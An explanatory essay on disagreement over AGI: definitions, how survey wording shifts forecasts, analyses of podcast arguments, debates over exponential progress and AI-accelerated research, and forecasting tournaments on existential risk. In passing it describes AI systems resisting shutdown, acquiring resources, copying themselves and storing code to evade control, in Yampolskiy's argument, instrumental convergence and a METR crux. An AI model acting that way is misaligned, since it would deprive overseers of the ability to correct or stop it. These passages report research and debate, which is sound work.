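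People who share a definition can still disagree. The 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey all had the same one, but 23 said AGI already exists, another 25 expected it within two years, and four said nobody can build it. They may disagree about the facts, or they may have different ideas of what "a wide range" of tasks includes. To find out, someone would have to ask them which tasks they had in mind.

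### When people care who gets the word

Some arguments about a word continue even after everyone has explained what they mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed words such as "art" and "democracy", which people use to praise something complicated while disagreeing about which parts of it matter most. One person might call a country democratic because voters can remove the government, while another refuses to because rich donors choose the candidates. Even if they agreed on all the facts and coined two new words, neither would be satisfied, because each wants the praise implied by "democracy" to go to countries with the feature they value. Gallie thought such arguments could go on forever and still be worth having, because each side has to defend its priorities.

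Definitions of AGI depend partly on what people consider important. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, which gives little or no weight to a parent's unpaid care for a child. Hendrycks and colleagues give credit for reasoning and memory whether or not anyone would pay for them. LEAP sets a cost limit, so an AI that outdid every professional at ten times the price would not qualify. That limit makes sense for someone who wants to know about jobs, but not for someone worried about an AI that designs weapons.

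The comparison with democracy is limited, because many people who use the term AGI fear AGI and do not mean the term as praise. Part of the problem is also vagueness, which more careful writing could fix. Two forecasters who don't say whether their definitions of AGI cover robots may have no conflict of values.

### Should researchers drop the term?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that the term AGI creates an "illusion of consensus". Because everyone has heard of AGI, people assume that they agree on what it is and that researchers should build it. The paper objects to people citing AGI as though its meaning were settled, not to contested concepts as such. Researchers who work on privacy or fairness know that people disagree about what those words mean, and the disagreement helps bring out conflicting values.

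Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings of the word "general" alone in AI research. A system may be general because it does many kinds of tasks, because it works on data unlike its training data, or because it handles pictures and sound as well as text. A system can have one of these abilities without the others, and in most papers researchers don't say which they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

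Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the argument that AGI should remain a goal because better definitions could solve the problem. Their main example is a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues, which separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and grades AI by levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed. But they reply that AGI appeals to people because it gives the field one grand aim, and that this conflicts with having many specific ones. They add that a careful definition won't remove the term's many utopian and dystopian associations.

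This is a better argument against AGI as a goal than against AGI as a term in forecasts. A forecaster needs a threshold that people can recognize, whether or not anyone should aim for it. The joint essay in Asterisk also shows that opponents can use the term productively after defining it in a few lines.

Researchers have also tried replacing the term, but the replacement was ambiguous too. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because it would associate their questionnaire with a particular group, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should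 perhaps have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most working people do.

Other researchers used the same label for different things. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, the H stands for "human-level", and machines need to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Even specialists now confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the results of a survey that asked about every task. A reader would conclude that researchers expect machines to match a typical person at most jobs by 2047, but the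 researchers gave that date for the much harder standard of outperforming workers at every task.

### How wording moves the dates

The survey behind that 2047 date is the best evidence of how much wording matters. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run it four times. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked one random group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, a milestone they called full automation of labor. Both groups were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

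The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, and the other rounds had similar gaps. The answers should be close, since a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, and the rest are from Grace and colleagues.

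| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Asking researchers when AI will be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, makes their forecast 56 years later, a larger shift than the 19 years by which the task forecast moved closer over eight years of AI progress that included the arrival of ChatGPT. The gap between the two forecasts has narrowed since 2022, but the latest answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect the events of 2026. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

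Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about jobs first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Researchers may also believe that a job is more than the tasks in it. Narayanan similarly predicts that people will keep doing the work between the tasks. In that case the gap would partly reflect a belief about work, though only if respondents don't count the work in between as a task.

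The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which HLMI would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Different ideas of a task or a job can't explain this gap, because both groups were given the same definition. Many researchers apparently have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked.

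AI Impacts tries to catch misunderstandings by having people explain aloud what they think the questions mean as they take a draft of the survey. Its staff also keep asking in several ways because early rounds showed that how they asked affected the answers, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. News stories usually give only one of the resulting dates. Because the answers depend on how the question is asked, an eight-year difference between two surveys, such as LEAP's 2050 for AGI and the latest AI Impacts survey's 2042 for every task, is weak evidence that the respondents disagree.

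### When a contract depends on it

OpenAI and Microsoft had to define AGI because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and those rights did not extend to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports from December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter. A very profitable shopping assistant might pass it, but a system that did most human work would fail if it earned little in a competitive market.

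OpenAI and Microsoft have since made their deal depend less on the definition of AGI. In October 2025 they announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. The definition still affected revenue, because OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again so that those payments continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The payments therefore didn't depend on whether Brockman was right when he hinted a few months later that the era of AGI might have begun.

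## Which premises do optimists and pessimists dispute?

People who agree on what AGI means can still disagree about whether it will wipe out humanity, take their jobs or replace their friends. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. To find out which kinds optimists and pessimists dispute, they analyzed a podcast on which the computer scientist Lex Fridman interviews researchers, company leaders and critics of AI, usually for two or three hours. The September 2026 version of their study covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two they could not obtain.

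### How software found the clashes

Comparing thousands of pairs of arguments by hand would take years, so Koçak and colleagues used three language models. At each of six steps, DeepSeek and Claude did the task separately, then GPT-4.1 checked both answers against the source material and made the final decision.

1. The models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
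2. From each summary they extracted the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, usually four to seven premises. They labeled every premise by type and noted whether the guest had stated it or only implied it. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.
3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.
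4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. They then asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. In 82 percent of the pairs, the answer was no.
5. In each of those pairs they looked for clashes, meaning a claim in one chain that is incompatible with a claim in the other, and labeled each clash by type.
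6. They asked whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If not, they counted it as a root.

Suppose Ben says AI will ruin legal careers and Ann says it won't. They disagree about how many junior lawyers firms will need and whether law schools will have to close. If they agreed on the number of juniors, they would probably agree about the schools too. Their disagreement about the schools therefore stems from their different forecasts of the demand for junior lawyers.

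Guests talk about some kinds of premise more than others, so a simple count of roots would mislead. If 39 percent of the premises in two chains are factual, and the speakers are equally likely to disagree about any premise, then 39 percent of the roots should be factual. Koçak and colleagues call this expected share the base rate. The table shows the actual share of roots for three topics, with the base rate in parentheses. An asterisk marks a difference between the two that is not statistically significant.

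| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%)* |
| Present facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%)* |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%)* | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%)* |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the root disagreements but only 39 percent of the premises. Guests disagree about present facts half as often as the share of such premises would predict. The pattern for jobs is similar, except that forecasts alone account for nearly half the root disagreements. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists use about the same mix of premises, so neither side argues more from values than the other.

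Human relationships are the exception, though a less certain one than the study's abstract implies. Koçak and colleagues write there that values and definitions play a distinctively larger role in this debate. Values account for 30 percent of the roots of disagreement about relationships, against 11 percent for existential risk, but guests also bring up values more often when they talk about relationships. Given that base rate, the excess of clashes over values and definitions could be due to chance, since the data contain only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Only 26 percent of the opposed pairs on relationships were incompatible; chatbots could, for example, comfort lonely old people and also draw others away from dating.

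Two disagreements illustrate these categories. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said that 80 percent of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman values real human contact and thinks AI should not replace it. His argument does not conflict with Kuyda's figure, so a better study of users' moods would not change his mind. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about cause and effect, specifically whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them is an emergency.

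### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The most detailed example pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. They appeared on different episodes and were not answering each other.

LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive gradually, with engineers first building systems as smart as a cat and adding safeguards as they go. He compared this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by fine-tuning it for decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety. He also argued that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. He concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

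Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing it would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He didn't say that nobody has ever done this, but the models added it as an implicit premise. He also argued that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could be sure of its properties, and that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

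The models found seven clashes between them, three of which they counted as roots:

- **A forecast:** will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?
- **A cause:** can good AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent?
- **A fact:** does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about risks that allow no second chance?

They treated the other four questions as consequences of the forecast: whether step-by-step safeguards work, whether engineers can guarantee obedience, whether better AI is also safer AI, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the right analogy.

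That last step is doubtful. If Yampolskiy came to accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he could still say that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs for a century. He and LeCun would still disagree about safeguards, so that disagreement seems separate from the one about how fast superintelligence will arrive.

Koçak and colleagues also conclude that the two men do not differ over values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun says that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both claims would be true of an AI that had a very small chance of causing a disaster each decade. Whether to build it would then depend on how much risk people should accept in return for its benefits, a value judgment that appears in neither chain.

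### How far to trust the percentages

The data come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and likes to discuss science and technology. A parliamentary debate or a union meeting might produce more clashes over values. The study also covers only the reasons guests gave in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Most of the paired speakers never had the chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

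Machine coding adds some error. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. But models had also written the summaries, and the students did not check the later steps, in which the models identified and labeled the clashes. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74 percent of the clashes on the final list. They traced 60 percent to exactly the same premises. When they found the same clash, they agreed on its type 85 percent of the time.

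Unspoken values are a more serious problem. Guests left 42.5 percent of their value premises implicit, compared with about 9 percent of their factual ones, so a method that works from transcripts could mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises when an argument needs them. They add that a months-long project in which opposing experts questioned each other also traced the disagreement to beliefs about causes and forecasts. The second reply is better, because the models' output about what a guest took for granted is only a guess, and in LeCun and Yampolskiy's case it left out the question of how much risk is acceptable.

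### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society mainly because they have different beliefs about how technology develops over the long run. Technical knowledge of today's AI does not settle the question. They deliberately do not address whether the transformation would be good or bad.

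Fisher and Severini call people who expect a transformation transformationalists and people who doubt it skeptics, and divide each camp by how sure its members are. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, for example, wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict the technical route to it and that the route was not important. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or a distraction. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini count as a strong skeptic, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

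According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and science cannot prove any of the answers.

- **Can anything non-biological be intelligent?** Philosophers such as John Searle argued that intelligence may depend on features of living things that no machine has.
- **How far ahead is it reasonable to predict?** The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws trends from the Big Bang to the 2040s, while Acemoglu stops at ten years.
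- **Will technical progress speed up, hold steady or slow down?** Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If each innovation makes the next one easier, progress runs away. If bottlenecks multiply faster, it stagnates. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means that research effort has to double in that time just to keep discoveries coming at the same rate.

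The question about non-biological intelligence now matters least for forecasts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be valid whether or not the AI that helped find it understands mathematics. If software drafts contracts well, a law firm may hire fewer juniors even if Searle was right that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The question about time frames has also become less important, because many of the disputed forecasts are for the next few years, which fall within Acemoglu's ten-year limit.

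The remaining dispute is over the path of technical progress. For many purposes, where progress levels off matters more than whether it does. Fisher and Severini ask too much of transformationalists when they require them to show that progress will stay exponential, because progress that leveled off far above human ability would also transform society. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 2026, goes further and predicts major changes even if AI's abilities froze at their current level.

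### Exponentials and S-curves

Something grows exponentially if it keeps doubling at regular intervals. An S-curve is nearly impossible to tell apart from an exponential early on, but its growth slows after an inflection point halfway up and it approaches a ceiling. For example, if AI can do one-hour tasks today and the length of task it can do doubles at each step, that length goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 hours. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 64 hours, it goes 1, 2.0, 3.8, 7.2, 13, 22, 32. After three steps the gap is less than an hour, which measurement error could easily hide. After six steps, the exponential forecast is twice the S-curve forecast.

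Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes off before the old one flattens, so progress as a whole remains exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole has limits too, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of a large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answered that they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take.

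Both kinds of curve have misled people. As Fisher and Severini recount, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that by 2025 technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it has reached about 92 percent.

People had the same argument again in February 2026, over METR's time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the results of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. An S-curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, so the fit implied that time horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 level, or a few hours. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential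 forecasts are, not to make their own forecast, and they said the data alone could not rule out either curve.

Later results exceeded that ceiling. Anthropic reports that its models went from tasks of about an hour and a half to 12-hour tasks in a year. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with tasks that take people much longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some AI abilities were still improving exponentially.

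Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's overall ability is its basic language ability multiplied by its trained reasoning ability, with each following its own S-curve. They proved that if several such curves start one after another, their product grows roughly exponentially until the last one starts to flatten. This is very close to Kurzweil's picture, except that the growth ends if nobody finds another technology. So the exponential and S-curve camps may agree about everything that has happened so far and disagree only about whether new breakthroughs will keep coming.

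### AI that helps with AI research

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how recursive self-improvement, in which AI itself finds the breakthroughs, could make progress faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 24 months, and growth would in theory become infinite. In practice, according to the paper, limits usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before that.

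Fisher and Severini wrote before anyone had much data on whether this loop had started, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

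Skeptics can point to the work that AI has not sped up as the bottleneck. If AI makes half of a job instant, the whole job goes only twice as fast, which engineers call Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, METR's Thomas Kwa observes that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the output of code only so far. If that work took half of an engineer's time, for example, output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that other work limits output less strictly than that, or that much of the extra code is less useful.

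Research judgment, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, is the most likely remaining bottleneck. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A second AI, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 percent of the time. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Models did worse in METR's own tests, where, according to Newsroom America, they designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

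OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows the same unevenness in everyday work. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these reports. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's figures with the extrapolated curves and found that AI does much worse on messy real work, and that the gap is growing. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from METR's findings and wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. They disagree mostly about which measurements to extrapolate. That fits Fisher and Severini's view that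 the dispute is about how progress works rather than what AI can do now.

Acemoglu's argument, quoted by Fisher and Severini, helps explain this uneven record. He reasoned that when there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI has to learn mostly from what people do in similar situations, and so will not outperform them. Anthropic regularly tests how much faster a model can make the code that trains a small AI, which is a clear measure of success. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. That result does not contradict Acemoglu, because his argument is about work without such a measure. Choosing a research direction is work of that kind, so progress in research judgment would be a better test of his view.

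### Where the two studies agree

Koçak and colleagues counted disagreements among podcast guests, while Fisher and Severini interpreted writers they had selected. Their findings were similar despite the different methods, and neither study traces the dispute mainly to present facts. Two of the three roots of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement are beliefs about how technology develops, namely whether AI will advance gradually and whether past countermeasures are a guide. The debate over jobs is also about history. Optimists expect AI to create new work as earlier machines did, and pessimists reply that earlier machines did not replace thinking.

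Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement as researchable questions, whereas Fisher and Severini think the questions behind the debate may never have full answers. Which view is right depends on the question. Researchers can test whether AI's research judgment is improving, and they may know much more within a year or two. If it matches the best scientists' judgment, people who expect it to remain a bottleneck will have to find another one or change their forecasts. Nobody can fully test whether good AI systems would stop a rogue superintelligence until such a superintelligence exists. Experiments with weaker systems can help, but Yampolskiy could reply that they show only how weaker systems behave.

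## Why did long structured debates change so few minds?

LeCun and Yampolskiy spoke on separate podcast episodes, so neither had to answer the other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with views like theirs argue directly for weeks, with moderators keeping the discussion civil. Most participants finished with views close to the ones they started with.

### The 2022 tournament

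The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods ranging from a few years to the rest of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

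*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did little to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe, a broader category, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear and biological risks, but the difference was much greater for AI.

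The groups often agreed about the near term. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. They disagreed much more about extinction, where their estimates differed eightfold.

Readers suggested that the debate had not been good enough. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent partly on other topics was too short to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

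### Eleven against eleven

The institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, was smaller and dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published their full report in March 2024, and an article followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

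The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10 percent. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

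Participants forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That means either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics began by reading essays that make the case for concern, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question AI risk experts. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent. They summarized each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

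| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent. Only one explicitly credited the project's discussions. That person went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to a scenario that is still far from skeptical, in which AI takes over without immediately killing everyone.

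Five of the skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The group's median forecast rose slightly, while its mean fell.

### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first, which the tournament's critics had already offered, was that the participants didn't engage enough, were the wrong people, or didn't understand the other side.

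At the end of the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups said the skeptics' case was that many unprecedented things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing every person is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both said the concerned case was that AI is improving fast, that nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and that companies have reasons to be careless. Both also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

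The concerned group's own list began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' version left out this important claim, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out. The claim is the mirror image of the skeptics' own main argument, and someone who accepts it will start from a high estimate of the risk instead of a low one. The skeptics more often described their opponents as arguing that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

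Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right because, although participants clearly engaged, someone can summarize an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants said the other group misunderstood them.

### What makes a crux useful

The second explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to find a crux, an event in the next few years that would bring their forecasts together.

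Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent if AI learns to copy itself and evade shutdown, and zero if it doesn't. Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will learn this, and Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Ann therefore puts the overall risk at 20 percent (0.8 × 25) and Ben puts it at 2.5 percent (0.1 × 25), a gap of 17.5 points. Once they find out whether AI has learned to do it, they will both put the risk at 25 percent or both put it at zero.

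Now suppose they both give the event a 50 percent chance. Ann puts the risk at 30 percent if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, while Ben says 4 percent and 1 percent. Their overall forecasts are again 20 and 2.5 percent. If the event happens, they will be 26 points apart, and if it doesn't, 9 points apart. Those gaps average 17.5 points, so Ann and Ben should expect, on average, to disagree as much as they do now.

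This is true in general. Let *p* be the shared probability of the event, *a*₁ and *b*₁ Ann's and Ben's risk estimates if it happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their estimates if it doesn't. If Ann's estimate is higher in both cases, the expected gap is *p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀), which is her present forecast minus his. If Ben's estimate is higher in one case, the expected gap is larger than the present one. So a crux can narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, on average, only if they disagree about how likely the event is. It works best if they agree about what the event would mean.

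One of the institute's two measures of a crux is the value of information, which is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With this score, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can count for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent, which suits a study with many tiny forecasts.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and gives a crux a 35 percent chance of happening. She would raise her forecast to 28 percent if it happened and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. If her new forecast is *q* and her old one is *r*, the expected improvement in her log score is *q* log(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)). Using base 10 logarithms, that is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35 and 65 percent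 gives a value of information of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The crux therefore has about 2 percent of the value of knowing the outcome, which was enough to match some of the concerned group's best questions.

The value of discrimination is two people's disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect after the crux resolves, so a positive value means they can expect to converge. Their disagreement is measured by how much each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Like the simple gap in points, the value can't be positive if both people give the event the same probability.

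There is also a limit on how far people can expect their forecasts to move. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1 percent would therefore contradict themselves by expecting more than a 10 percent chance of rising to 1 percent. During the project, one skeptic guessed that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50 percent chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

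### The search for a crux before 2030

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour each on four, some of which repeated or refined questions from the 33.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the question's effect for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael, gave the following forecasts.

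| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To combine the pair's two probabilities for METR's finding, the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the log scale the disagreement shrinks by 5.35 percent, which is where the study's headline figure of 5 percent comes from. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, which is what remains after taking 5.35 percent off the original gap.)

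Even that one point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. If Blake had also said 31.5 percent, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points.

The most likely way for them to converge is for METR to find nothing, because Yael would then worry less and Blake would hardly change. If METR did find the abilities, both would worry more, but Yael would move so much further that they would end up 30 points apart. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but sees only a 1 percent chance of such a finding.

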